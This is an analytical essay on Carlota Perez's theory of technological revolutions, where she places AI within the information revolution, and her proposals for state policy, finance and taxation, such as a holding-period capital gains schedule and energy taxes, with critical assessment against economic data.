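# Carlota Perez's policy conclusions for governing AI and digital platforms

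## Perez's theory of technological revolutions and where she places AI

Carlota Perez is a British-Venezuelan scholar of innovation who studies how new technologies spread through an economy and what governments have done, or failed to do, to share the gains. According to *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), she was the founding Director of Technological Development at Venezuela's Ministry of Industry from 1980 to 1983 and created the country's first venture capital fund there. Her best-known book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, came out in 2002, and she is writing a sequel about the role of the state.

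Perez began developing her theory in the mid-1970s, when she joined a research team at the Central University of Venezuela and looked for structural causes of the sudden rise in the oil price. She went through the main technologies introduced since the car replaced the horse, and found that every one of them used oil or electricity or consisted of some petrochemical. She then noticed that microelectronics were getting cheaper just as oil was getting more expensive. She concluded that cheap chips would replace cheap oil as the driver of innovation.

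### Five revolutions and their phases

Perez uses "technological revolution" to mean a cluster of interrelated technologies, with a cheap key input and a new infrastructure, that transforms the whole economy. A single invention does not qualify, however important. She counts five revolutions since the 1770s. The dates below come from a chart in her *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (2012).

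| Revolution | Start and leading countries | Turning point | Golden age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution (machines, factories, canals) | 1771, Britain | 1793–97 | Great British leap |
| Steam and railways | 1829, Britain | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875, Britain, US, Germany | 1890–95 | Belle Époque, Progressive Era |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908, US | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US | Post-war boom |
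| Information and communications technology (ICT) | 1971, US | 2007–? | None yet |

These dates are approximate. In 2012 Perez dated the start of the fourth revolution to Ford's Model T in 1908, but in 2024 she dated it to his assembly line in 1913. In the 2025 interview she dated the Belle Époque, the golden age of the steel revolution, from 1871 to 1914, which would mean it began four years before the revolution itself.

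In Perez's account, each revolution follows the same sequence over roughly fifty to sixty years. It begins with the installation period, two or three decades of experiment, bubbles, job losses and rising inequality, led by financial capital. Financial capital is her term for money that moves easily in search of quick returns, while production capital is money committed to making goods and services over years. Finance leads at this stage because it can move to the new technology, whereas managers who did well with the old one have habits and plants that fit it. *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?* (Perez, 2017) describes how many such managers in the 1970s bought other companies or shifted production to countries with cheaper labour rather than take up computers. Investors without these ties funded the newcomers.

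Share prices eventually stop reflecting what the new companies earn. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, quotes Perez giving this gap between paper values and real values as one reason the boom cannot last. The crash begins the turning point, a period of crisis and political conflict in which governments may rebuild laws, public bodies and social policy to fit the new technologies. Perez calls this rebuilding "institutional recomposition". If it happens, a deployment period follows, in which production capital leads, the state gives direction and the benefits can spread. She calls a deployment period with strong and widely shared growth a "golden age".

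Technological revolutions do not guarantee a golden age. Perez (2021) pointed out in *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead* that Hitler and Stalin also used Ford's methods. Her whole case for government action depends on people being able to choose how to use technology, because policy could do little if technology fixed the outcome.

### AI as a third stage of the information revolution

Perez (2024) bases her argument in *What Is AI's Place in History?* on the distinction between a revolutionary technology and a technological revolution. She grants that AI is a revolutionary technology that will create industries and transform or eliminate others. But she places it inside the information revolution, because AI depends on the internet, the internet depends on cheap and powerful microprocessors, and all of them mechanise mental work. The first stage of that revolution, from the 1970s,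 consisted of microprocessors, computers and software. The second, from the 1990s, consisted of the internet and the globalisation that came with it. AI, with robotics and networked devices, may be the third.

Perez compares AI most closely to plastics. In the 1930s, midway through the mass-production revolution, manufacturers took up polystyrene, nylon and synthetic rubber. These materials had almost unlimited uses and spread into every industry from textiles to construction. They made many skills worthless and wrecked the economies of several countries that exported natural materials. But the economy they spread through already ran on cheap oil and mass production, and they reinforced that pattern.

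A second comparison in the same article, with Bessemer steel, supports her case less well. Bessemer steel appeared in the 1860s, midway through the age of iron and railways, and at first only improved existing engines and ships. A decade or so later, cheap steel was the foundation of the next revolution. Perez allows that a late technology can either blend into the current revolution, as plastics did, or be a forerunner of the next. She expects AI to blend in, and thinks it may also prepare a sixth revolution around biotechnology, nanotechnology and new materials. In 1865 it would have been hard to tell which kind of latecomer steel was, and it may be no easier to tell with AI today.

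She has held this view since before the current AI systems existed. In 2017, responding to Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, whose book *The Second Machine Age* treats AI and robotics as the start of a new era, she placed both technologies in an advanced stage of the ICT revolution. Her wording has since become firmer. In 2024 she wrote that AI "may plausibly evolve" into a third leap, and on the current page for her *Research Project* she writes that a third wave has begun.

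### Why the dating decides the policy

Perez assigns the state different tasks at different stages of a technological revolution, so its role in governing AI depends on whether AI starts a new revolution or arrives in the middle of one. In the early decades, nobody knows what the new technologies are good for, and she wants the state to leave room for experiment. Her 2012 article said only that the state had to move aside so that markets could choose. By 2025 she had added that governments should also protect the people and regions that lose jobs and skills. She faults the free-market governments that came to power after the stagflation of the 1970s for giving finance free rein without providing this protection.

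At the turning point, the potential of the technologies is known and, in Perez's view, finance has begun to serve itself. She argues that the state should then work on "tilting the playing field", using tax, regulation and public spending to make socially useful investment the more profitable choice.

The dating also determines which historical periods are useful for comparison. Perez argued in 2017 that if a second machine age is only now beginning, the one true parallel is England in the first decades of the industrial revolution, and there is little to learn from a single case. If the world is instead at the turning point of a fifth revolution, the 1840s, the 1890s and the 1930s are all relevant. Having more precedents to learn from is a reason to hope that her classification is right, but it isn't evidence that it is.

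If AI is in fact the start of a sixth revolution, Perez's own theory implies that governments should hold back from steering it for now. Much of what she recommends would then come decades too early for AI, even if it suited the older digital industries. Her advice to protect people who lose their work would still apply, because since 2025 she has given it for both the early and later stages of a revolution.

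### Testing the classification

In the 2025 interview, Perez named three features that make a set of technologies a revolution. The technologies raise productivity and cut costs across the economy, they reinforce one another so that skill in one helps with the others, and they bring a new infrastructure that widens markets. She was explaining why green technologies do not qualify (an expert in solar power is not automatically an expert in wind), but the same test is worth applying to AI.

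Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI has greatly raised productivity in AI research but not in the economy as a whole. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had access to internal data at the AI company Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of economy-wide productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% together with the stock market boom. Most of that increase came from spending rather than from workers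 producing more per hour.

Furman's finding means that AI does not yet pass the first test on its own, but the finding supports Perez's classification less than it seems to. In her scheme, the early decades of a revolution bring creative destruction across the entire economy, with some industries growing explosively while others stagnate or decline. Steady productivity gains everywhere come only with the golden age. Small overall gains would therefore also be compatible with the early years of a sixth revolution. METR's finding is harder to reconcile with the plastics comparison, because nylon did not double the speed at which chemists invented better nylon. If the same acceleration reaches biology and materials, Bessemer steel will look like the better parallel.

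AI easily passes the second test, but mostly in combination with chips, software and the internet, which is why Perez groups it with them.

The third test, new infrastructure, gives the most support to Perez's view that AI belongs to the information revolution. Her examples are canals, railways, the ocean telegraph, highways and the internet, all of which gave producers access to new markets. AI reaches its users over the existing internet. Data centres could be considered new infrastructure, and a Financial Times column that The Irish Times reprinted in August 2025 put spending on them by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $750 billion over two years. On a strict reading they do not count, because they supply computing power and open no new route to customers. But Perez's project page lists electricity among the infrastructures of past revolutions, and an electricity grid also supplies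 power rather than access to markets. On balance, AI in 2026 fits better inside the information revolution than outside it, though the productivity test is still open.

### The golden age that has not come

Perez's account of the revolution to which she assigns AI has a more serious problem. In 2012 she wrote that the world was at a turning point and that, after the collapse of the Nasdaq and the meltdown of 2007–08, "the pendulum is ready to swing back" towards production and an active state, but it did not swing back. The four earlier turning points in her chart lasted between two and fourteen years, while the present one has lasted nineteen, counting from 2007 as she did then.

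She concedes the delay. The record has been broken, she told Lebdioui, for the length of both the installation period and the turning point. Her shortest explanation dates from 2021: the crisis of 2008 was not dire enough to make politicians reshape the real economy, and they saved finance instead. In June 2022 she gave a longer one in an essay called *A long delayed golden age*. Just Two Things' *29 June 2022. Innovation* (2022), a newsletter on futures research, lists its six reasons:

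- the revolution concerns mental rather than manual labour;
- it is global, and so more complex;
- its infrastructure, the internet, arrived late;
- global finance has great power;
- political leaders stay in office into old age;
- China has risen.

On the page of Carlota Perez's *Articles and Blogs* she singles out China and a global finance detached from production as the main ones.

*Why is Digital Transformation Taking So Long?* (Digital Economy Dispatch, 2022) quotes Perez calling the continued separation of finance from production "the most acute impediment" to a golden age. Public money went into propping up banks, asset prices rose with little connection to the real economy, and owners of assets grew richer while people on salaries grew poorer. While speculation pays this well, investors have no reason to return to slower and more useful projects. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who met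 Perez when she lectured at IBM in 2005, has asked her from time to time when deployment would start. He reports that she answered each time that the necessary financial correction had not yet happened.

This is a plausible account of what went wrong after 2008, but a weaker defence of the theory. The global reach of the information revolution, its focus on mental work and the bank rescues were all already visible in 2012, when Perez judged the pendulum ready to swing. Because she gave six causes for the delay after the fact, it is also hard to say how long a delay would have to be to count against her theory.

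Just Two Things uses Perez's own model to reach a different conclusion, that deployment has already happened. Amazon, Google and Facebook started between 1994 and 2004, around the dot-com crash, and then grew by selling services to ordinary customers, much as General Motors did in the 1930s. The wealth was not shared, but on this reading that is normal. The newsletter describes the deployment of steel and electricity, from 1893 to 1908, as a time of extreme inequality and violent strikes, and the deployment of cotton and canals as one of wage suppression. Political settlements came only at the end, with the Reform Act of 1832 and the Liberal welfare reforms from 1906. On this timeline, the next surge would begin in the late 2020s.

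This objection concerns more than dates. If earlier deployment periods were so unequal, the boom after 1945 was an exception, and Perez is generalising from it. Her own figures do not rule this out, because they begin in 1917 and cover only one complete cycle. The 2012 article shows the richest tenth of Americans taking nearly half of all income before the crashes of 1929 and 2007, and about a third in the 1950s and 1960s. For the earlier golden ages, she claims more broadly that each one lifted a further layer of society: an urban middle class in the Victorian boom and highly skilled workers in the Belle Époque. That can be true even if the period was harsh for most people.

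### Will there be an AI crash?

If a golden age still requires a financial correction, a collapse of AI shares might provide it. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," Perez said in the August 2025 column. She added that the bursting of an AI bubble could set off wider upheaval, because capital markets had turned to speculative games such as crypto and global debt exceeded three times world output. She gave no date for a crash. She claims only that a crash comes before a golden age, and the crashes of 2000 and 2008 show that a crash does not always lead to one.

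Past booms give some reason to expect a fall. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, looked at some 200 booms that required a physical buildout and found that three in four ended in a bust, with share prices down a median 58% within three years of their peak. As in those cases, outside money, much of it debt, is paying for AI construction, which is a danger sign. But AI lacks another danger sign of past busts, building ahead of paying customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the cost of those committed for the next two years.

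Share prices have already fallen substantially. The Nasdaq Composite stood at 24,315 on November 5, about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, November 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*), and at 24,187 on December 4 (Xinhua, December 2026, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...*). Chip makers have done worse, with the PHLX index of their shares losing a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., December 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*). These losses are painful but still well short of the typical bust. Even a fall of 58% would meet only the first of Perez's conditions, because governments could respond as they did in 2008, by rescuing finance and leaving the rest unchanged.

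## The settlement after 1945 and the role of the state today

Perez takes most of her advice for the present from the decades after the Second World War, when millions of factory workers in the rich countries came to own a house, a car and kitchen appliances. In her account, mass production needed mass consumption because an assembly line is profitable only if it turns out huge quantities of the same thing, and the unemployed of the 1930s could not afford to buy them. Military orders provided the missing demand during the war. Perez argued in September 2021 that these orders showed how productive the factories could be and how much they depended on mass demand. Governments then designed their post-war policies to keep that demand going.

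### How the settlement worked

Perez gave her fullest account of these policies in December 2018. Governments legalised and encouraged unions that covered a whole industry instead of a single trade. Such a union could raise pay at every carmaker at once, in step with productivity, so no firm gained an edge by paying less. The firms competed on brands instead, and their workers could afford more of what they made. Unemployment insurance and pensions kept household incomes steady enough to pay a mortgage. Public bodies such as Fannie Mae, the US agency that buys home loans from lenders, backed the mortgages, and new highways opened up land for the houses. The armed forces were industry's other major customer throughout the Cold War.

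In *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age?*, a 2017 discussion in strategy+business, Perez said the ideal policy for mass production was to make energy and materials cheap and labour expensive, because well-paid workers with cheap fuel would buy what the factories made. Public spending on schools and health care left families with more money to spend on goods. Suburban life created jobs in construction, retail and government, which made up for those lost to machines.

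Perez therefore concludes that political choices, rather than the nature of the work, made factory jobs well paid. When "middle-income" jobs moved from the West to China, she pointed out in 2018, they immediately became low-income jobs. She thinks political choices could now make service jobs middle-income too. She may be giving politics too much credit, since Chinese factory wages have risen substantially without independent unions.

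The settlement was also international. The Bretton Woods agreements of 1944, which created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, gave currencies and trade a stable framework. The Marshall Plan paid for European reconstruction and so created demand for American equipment.

Perez holds that government also adopted the structure of firms such as General Motors and General Electric, which had split themselves into divisions, each with its own managers and a clearly defined function, under one head office. In 2018 she credited Franklin Roosevelt with making this change in the US government, while her essay *Una revolución inconclusa* (Pérez, 2020) dates it to the war and the years just after. Neither text names an agency that copied a firm. The US government had separate departments for foreign affairs, war and finance from 1789, long before General Motors existed, so this part of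 her account needs more evidence than she gives.

Dosi (2025), in *The coupling between the dissolution of the old social pact*, describes much the same bargain. Wages rose with productivity, so the split of income between wages and profits stayed roughly constant, and employers kept tight control over how people worked. But Dosi belongs to the same school of innovation economics as Perez, so his agreement is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

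### The fall in top incomes

In 2018, Perez cited the share of US income that went to the richest 1% of taxpayers as evidence that these choices worked. It fell from 24% in the 1920s to 10% in the post-war golden age, then returned to 24% in the 1990s and 2000s. She took the figures from Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez, who reconstructed top incomes from tax records. Saez's 2016 update of their series, *Striking it Richer*, gives almost 24% for the late 1920s, about 9% for the 1960s and 1970s and 23.5% for 2007, so she reports this part correctly. For the richest tenth, she gives a fall from 60% to 34%, but the starting figure is wrong. She put it at nearly half in a 2012 article, and in Saez's series the share stayed below 51% in every year up to 2015.

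The timing of the fall is a bigger problem for her argument than its size. The richest tenth's share of income dropped from about 45% to 32.5% within four years during the war, then barely moved until the 1970s. Saez concludes that the war itself played "a key and lasting role". Most of the fall at the very top came from shrinking dividends and other income from capital, which industry unions do little to explain. Piketty and Saez (2001) found in *Income Inequality in the United States, 1913-1998* that the share of top salaries was also flat before the war and dropped steeply during it.

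Saez also provides the best support for Perez. The incomes of the rich normally recover after a slump. Saez thinks the war caused much of the fall in inequality, but he credits the taxes and regulation of the New Deal, Roosevelt's reform programme of the 1930s, with preventing such a recovery until the 1970s.

Other economists think the fall in inequality was smaller. For the years before 1966, researchers have to rely on published tables that group taxpayers by income bracket, so they must estimate where the richest tenth begins. Piketty and Saez did this by assuming that top incomes follow a mathematical curve called the Pareto distribution. In *Pareto's Limits*, Geloso and Toda (2024) used a method without this assumption, which proved more accurate when checked against individual tax records from later years. Their estimates for the 1920s and 1930s hardly differ from the old ones, but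 they show higher inequality from the 1940s to the 1960s. They also cite earlier work that found more levelling during the Depression and less during the war. That would fit Perez's account better, because the New Deal began in 1933.

Economists also dispute the recent rise in inequality. According to Brookings' *Measuring income inequality*, one team finds that the top 1%'s share of income after taxes and benefits rose from 9% in 1960 to 15% in 2019, while another finds that it rose from 8% to 9%. If the second team is right, a new settlement would have much less inequality to reverse than Perez supposes.

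### Three tasks for the state

In October 2025 Perez told Lebdioui that, while researching her next book, she had found three areas in which the leading countries made major changes before each golden age. The state gave the economy a direction and equipped itself to pursue it, dealt with the powerful, and fostered the common good. This is her most systematic description of institutional recomposition, and most of her current proposals fit under one of these three tasks.

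A government gives growth a direction by deciding what kind its taxes, rules and spending should favour. After 1945, they favoured growth built on suburbs and the Cold War. Perez argues that today they should favour growth that is "smart, green, fair and global", a phrase she used in 2021 and again in 2025. "Smart" means using information technology to turn goods into services, as streaming did with records. "Green" means using far less energy and material. "Fair" means spreading incomes more evenly within the rich countries, and "global" means developing the poorer ones.

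Perez would reverse the post-war price policy. In *Using the history of technological revolutions to understand the present* (Perez, 2021), she argues that the world economy now needs expensive fossil fuels and materials, so that firms make money by saving them. Her favourite example is the refrigerator. A company would rent out a model that lasts for decades, repair it with 3D-printed parts and lower the rent as it aged, so that people just leaving poverty could afford it. To make this profitable, the law would hold producers or sellers responsible for each product until its disposal. She expects the change to create hundreds of thousands of jobs but gives no calculation.

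Solar power is better evidence that governments can tilt the playing field in this way. Germany required grid operators to buy solar electricity at a price that was profitable for producers, and Chinese subsidies and economies of scale then brought the cost down. By contrast, in 2025 Perez dismissed the EU Green Deal and the US Inflation Reduction Act as "isolated patches" on the old framework.

Perez also wants the state to change how it works. She wrote in 2018 that governments cannot manage networked technologies with "bureaucratic pyramids isolated from citizens". She wants flexible public services that run on shared platforms, and she wants citizens and businesses to have a say in decisions. National governments would act as brokers between global institutions above them and cities and regions below. In 2021 she said that government had to become "as agile as Amazon". Amazon is a strange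 model for someone who wants to restrain giant companies, and a state cannot stop serving a citizen the way Amazon can drop a failed product. Perez asks for both more consultation and more speed, but does not say which should take priority when they conflict.

Handling the powerful covers regulating monopolies and finance, but also maintaining a stable peace between countries and enough agreement among national elites. Perez sees a mismatch between banks and large companies, which operate worldwide, and the governments that tax and regulate them at home. In 2018 she called for a supranational authority with the power to tax, but admitted in the same text that nationalism had made any such attempt "chimerical". In 2021 she asked more modestly for global rules on finance and parts of environmental policy, to stop countries undercutting one another. In her 2024 article on AI, she calls for an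 up-to-date equivalent of the post-war institutions but doesn't name any specific ones. The proposal has become less specific over time, perhaps because the politics have moved so far against it.

Perez calls the common good the most important of the three. It includes welfare, infrastructure, science, education, health and security. In 2025 she linked it to demand, as she does in her account of the post-war years. This time she expects demand to come mainly from equipment, infrastructure and high-tech services. She thinks only the development of many more countries can provide enough of it, because China and the West are competing for each other's markets. Factories for consumer goods would move to the global South, mining countries would process their own minerals with renewable energy, and the rich countries would sell them the machinery. But as her own solar example suggests, China already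 supplies much of the cheap green equipment, so workers in Europe and America may not get the orders.

### The part AI plays

Perez's scheme has no separate programme for AI. In 2018 she placed AI and robotics at one end of a wide range of activities, where automation would raise average productivity and create wealth. At the other end, people would do work that depends on human skill, at decent pay. In farming, for example, the range would run from computer-controlled greenhouses around cities to traditional organic methods.

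In March 2024 Perez added that AI is unlikely to serve social or environmental ends as long as financial markets remain unregulated and detached from production. As a start, she wanted governments to subsidise greener investment and to regulate platforms for their known harms. By 2025 she was complaining that innovators concentrated on games, space travel and social media, and now on military technology. That year she and the economist Daron Acemoglu also discussed how to steer AI in *Steering the AI revolution*, a podcast from the European think tank CEPS. One of its topics was whether the design of organisations should be a public concern, which is close to her argument about the structure of government.

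The green part of the plan looks harder now than it did in 2018. Perez relies on information technology being intangible, but AI needs enormous data centres full of chips. The August 2025 column in The Irish Times cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that global spending on data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029. Perez told Lebdioui that digital technologies "must also respond to the challenge" of sustainability, but did not say how.

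### Policy or war?

Much of the design of the American settlement predates the war. Congress passed the main laws on unions and social security in 1935, and Fannie Mae dates from 1938. This supports Perez's argument, but mass unemployment ended only with the war orders. She also concedes that political support for the policies depended on the war. She said in 2017 that business leaders in the 1930s opposed government intervention on principle and came to see the advantages of working with the state only through the war.

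Growth after the war also benefited from conditions that no government can create at will. Dosi attributes Europe's rapid growth to reconstruction, and America's to military spending along with infrastructure and social programmes. Perez treats the Cold War as a direction that society chose, but it also involved an enemy, which made large public budgets much easier to defend than a campaign for durable appliances would.

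Dosi adds that the Soviet Union was a "silent threat" that restrained capitalists at home. This explanation is limited, because he dates the settlement's end in most Western countries to the late 1970s or soon after, and the Soviet Union lasted until 1991. He thinks the settlement ended mainly because it succeeded. Expectations rose faster than results, social conflict intensified, and the ruling classes and much of the middle class became afraid. Perez instead blames mass production running out of new markets and productivity gains. The disagreement matters for her advice because, if Dosi is right, a new settlement could fit the technology perfectly and still collapse when secure workers asked for more than owners were willing to give.

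The pandemic is a rough test of whether a crisis is enough to produce a lasting settlement. In 2020 Perez compared it with the Second World War and wrote that the virus had ended the minimal, austere state. A year later she saw no better time than the post-pandemic reconstruction to set up a golden age. Governments had paid part of people's wages and handed out money on a previously unthinkable scale. Yet by October 2025 she was saying that "we are not doing very much" towards a golden age. The emergency brought back the active state but did not produce a lasting settlement. The war must have contributed more than alarm, and years of joint planning between business and government were likely part of it.

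### Who paid for the golden age

"We destroyed the environment and excluded the 'developing' world," Perez wrote of the postwar settlement in 2021. To pay high wages and still invest, the rich countries kept oil and raw materials cheap, which held back the countries that produced them. In 2025 she added that the suburbs had led to the climate crisis, and called these harms a lesson for the next golden age.

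The lesson is harder to apply than Perez implies, because the post-war settlement relied partly on cheap materials. A fair, global version would require both good wages and high prices for materials. She expects less waste and new markets in the South to cover the added cost. They might, but the post-war boom provides no evidence that they would.

The post-war settlement also had losers within rich countries. Dosi notes that deep inequalities remained, and that rich countries found it easier to send men to the moon than to end poverty in the ghettos. In the United States, federal housing agencies refused to back mortgages in many Black neighbourhoods, so residents there largely missed out on the home ownership that is central to Perez's account.

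### From one case to a rule

Perez claims that states carried out the three tasks before every golden age, and she plans to publish the full evidence in the book she is still writing. Her published examples from before the 1930s are brief. One is the social insurance that Bismarck introduced in Germany in the 1880s. Her chart dates the turning point to 1890–95, so those laws came earlier, in a period when she would expect finance to lead. The European countries that later copied him fit her pattern better.

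Comparisons between countries in the same period are more useful. Perez wrote in 2021 that in the steel era Britain kept to free markets and fell behind Germany, which had cartels and unions, and the United States, which protected its industries. She also compared present-day Germany and South Korea. The two have similar levels of inequality after taxes and benefits, but before them Germany is more unequal than Chile. South Korea reaches that level with far less redistribution, and it invests a much larger share of its output. This supports her view that governments do better to shape what the economy produces and pays than to correct the outcome afterwards, but the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

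Neither comparison shows that every golden age needs the three tasks, but both support her premise that politics can steer a technology.

### The 1930s as a source of hope

Perez tells people who find all this unrealistic that the 1930s looked just as hopeless. In 2017 she recalled that nobody could have imagined the hungry people in line at the soup kitchens owning a suburban home with a car at the door. In 2018 she said that independence for the European colonies had seemed equally impossible before the war. In her 2024 article she describes a future of polarisation, autocracy and climate disasters, and calls it "no worse than that of the 1930s".

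The historian Adam Tooze distrusts this kind of comfort. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that people who are uncertain turn to history and arrive at a story with a reassuring end, which they often leave unspoken. He is attacking the comparison between the AI race and the Manhattan Project and does not mention Perez, but one of his examples, the belief that an interregnum must lead to a new order, resembles her turning point. Perez has a partial defence, since she has said repeatedly that golden ages are not automatic. Her reply about the 1930s is more open to his criticism, because a war that killed tens of millions of people came between the soup kitchens and the suburbs. Anyone who expects history to repeat the ending has to account for that war too.

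Tooze also points out that private fortunes, junk bonds and financial engineering fund today's AI, and he repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. In the 1940s the US government was the biggest customer for the new factories and could redirect them by changing its orders. A government that tried to redirect AI today would put at risk investments that much of the stock market depends on, which makes the first of Perez's three tasks harder than it was for Roosevelt.

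## Proposals on finance, taxation and large technology companies

Perez doubts that AI will serve social ends while finance is detached from production, so she would focus first on the investors who fund AI rather than on AI itself. In March 2024 she called reconnecting finance with the real economy the "real goal".

### Why finance comes first

Perez gave her fullest diagnosis in *Innovation as Growth Policy* (2014), written with Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London who studies public investment in innovation. They argued that banks lend mainly to other financial firms, while industrial companies spend their profits on raising their own share prices. Fortune 500 companies had bought back $3 trillion of their own shares over the previous decade. Even venture capitalists wanted to sell their stakes within three years, although a major innovation can take fifteen to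 twenty.

Mazzucato and Perez argue that cheaper money does not solve this, because investors go where they see opportunities, and cheap credit without good opportunities ends up in speculation. In the 1990s American borrowers paid real interest of about 7%, yet technology companies made up 60% of new stock market listings at the height of the boom. In the 2000s the rate was only 2% to 5%, and financial companies' listings outnumbered those of technology companies two to one. The comparison is suggestive, but investors who had just lost heavily in the dot-com crash had reason to avoid technology at any interest rate.

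Perez does not think repairing finance is enough. In *Why IT and the green economy are the real answer* (2012), she warned that a healthy financial sector beside a "languid real economy" would find new ways to gamble. In December 2018 she ranked demand above tax reform, because investors stop speculating only if they can expect customers in the real economy.

AI only partly fits Perez's diagnosis that finance has become disconnected from production. Data centres are real equipment, and the companies that own most of them have long behaved like production capital. In January 2022 Wladawsky-Berger quoted the objection that Apple, Google and the other giants had grown by reinvesting their own profits, without needing investors' money. The AI boom has since drawn in a lot of outside money and debt, so it now fits her account better. But reconnecting finance with production would not by itself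 give AI a social purpose, because a company can invest patiently in real equipment and use it to sell advertising. For this reason Perez also wants taxes that favour some kinds of production over others.

### The capital gains schedule

Her most detailed proposal concerns capital gains tax, the tax on the profit from selling an asset. In December 2018 Perez suggested that the rate should depend on how long the seller had owned the asset. On a gain of $100,000, her schedule would work like this:

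| Time held | Rate | Tax | Seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one day | 90% | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Between one day and five years | Three or four steps down, rates not given | – | – |
| After five years | 10% | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| After ten years | 2% | $2,000 | $98,000 |

A same-day trader would have to make $980,000 to keep as much after tax as the ten-year investor keeps from a $100,000 gain. Perez mainly targets high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. She thinks it strongly resembles insider trading.

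The proposal does not specify how to treat losses. At a 90% rate, a day trader who makes $100,000 on some trades and loses $90,000 on others would owe $9,000 if the losses count and $90,000 if they don't, on a net gain of $10,000. In the United States, professional trading firms usually pay tax on their profits as ordinary business income, so a new capital gains schedule would miss many of the fastest traders unless Congress also changed how those firms are taxed. Pension funds and university endowments generally pay no capital gains tax, so they would not benefit from lower rates on longer-held investments.

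Perez has never presented these numbers as a finished plan. She introduced the 2018 schedule with "perhaps". An earlier version appears in her speech *Reforming finance for a new era economy* (Perez, 2011), in which she said she was no expert on specific proposals. In that version, the rate started very high and fell to zero after five years, an idea she credited to Lou Gerstner, the former head of IBM. In 2021 she repeated the aim of using tax and regulation to block short-term speculation, but she gave no rates then, in her 2024 article or in her 2025 interview, so she seems committed to the principle rather than the figures.

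The principle has the awkward consequence of greatly reducing taxes for technology founders. Under Perez's schedule, a founder who sold shares after ten years at a gain of $1 billion would pay $20 million. Perez gave the existing American rate as 15%, but by 2018 the richest taxpayers paid up to 23.8% in federal tax, or $238 million on the same gain. Her schedule would therefore cut the founder's bill by more than 90%. An engineer at the company could easily pay a higher tax rate on a salary than the founder paid on the gain.

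This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text, where she calls higher income taxes on "superstars" clearly necessary to reduce inequality. She also offers the schedule as a cure for both unfair taxation and short-termism, and cites Warren Buffett's complaint that he pays less tax than his secretary. Buffett, who is famous for holding shares for decades, would pay 2% under her schedule.

Perez does not propose a ceiling, though one would remove most of the conflict. A small American scheme of this kind already has a ceiling, generally $15 million. For shares that small companies have issued since July 2025, it exempts half of the gain from tax after three years of ownership, three quarters after four and all of it after five.

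### Taxing energy and materials instead of work

In 2018 Perez proposed "flipping" the tax system so that it taxed energy, materials and transport instead of wages and profits. This would make hiring people cheaper and wasting resources more expensive. She would also add tax breaks for repair and recycling, as Sweden has done.

She had argued for much of this before. In a 2014 paper, she and Mazzucato called for shifting taxes from salaries to energy and materials, and the University of Barcelona's *Carlota Pérez* (2017) reports a lecture in which she wanted to abolish taxes on work. In 2011 she also suggested a minimum price for oil and gas, with a tariff that would apply whenever the market price fell below it. An important difference is that the 2018 version would spare profits as well as wages.

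Perez has not said what replacing profit taxes with an energy tax would mean for AI, but a rough calculation suggests that it would be a large tax cut for the biggest companies. Alphabet, the parent of Google, reported about $20 billion in income tax for 2024 and used about 32 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. An energy tax of two cents per kilowatt-hour would have cost it about $640 million. Replacing the revenue from its income tax would require a rate of around 60 cents, several times what large companies pay for electricity. Technology companies earn far more per unit of energy than steelmakers or hauliers, so they would gain from the switch. The 2014 version of the proposal, which left profit taxes alone, suits Perez's aims better.

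Ending taxes on wages would probably affect automation more than the energy tax would. American employers and workers together pay 15.3% of most wages in payroll taxes, or $9,180 a year on a $60,000 salary. Removing that charge would make people noticeably cheaper to employ. A tax on electricity would add less to the price of the AI alternative, because most of its cost comes from chips rather than power.

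Data centres also cast doubt on the premise behind Perez's proposals as a whole. In *A new age of technological progress* (2014), Perez expected information technology to make possible a significant reduction in the use of energy and materials, through better products and logistics. The International Energy Agency put the electricity use of data centres at about 415 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, and expected it to more than double by 2030. But Perez mostly meant savings in the rest of the economy, where a saving of 2% would exceed everything data centres used in 2024. It is uncertain whether AI will bring such savings. Companies have little reason to look for them if energy stays cheap, so the growth of data centres strengthens the case for her energy tax, though it also gives less reason to share her optimism about the technology.

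Perez knows that taxing energy is politically difficult. In her 2025 interview with Lebdioui, she recalled the yellow-vest protests in France and the anger in London over charges on polluting vehicles. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on energy, and lower taxes on wages do not help people without jobs. The tax would also raise less money as people used less energy, but the welfare state she wants needs steady revenue.

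Expensive energy alone is not enough to bring about the change Carlota Perez wants. The *In the press* section of her website links to a March 2026 article on the Strait of Hormuz crisis, in which the management scholar Rita McGrath describes costly oil as "a feature" of the transition Perez has in mind. An oil shock encourages people to save energy, but the extra money goes to oil producers. With a tax, the government receives that money and can use it to lower the cost of employing people.

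### A tax on each trade

A financial transactions tax, a small charge on every trade in shares, currencies or other financial assets, would work alongside the capital gains schedule. In 2011 Perez wanted it to be insignificant for long-term investors and painful for super-fast traders. She has not given a rate. At 0.1%, the rate the European Commission proposed for shares that year, someone who bought $100,000 of shares and sold them ten years later at the same price would pay $200. Someone who bought and sold the same amount once a day for 250 trading days would pay $50,000. The charge applies whether or not a trade makes money, so it avoids the problem of how to treat losses.

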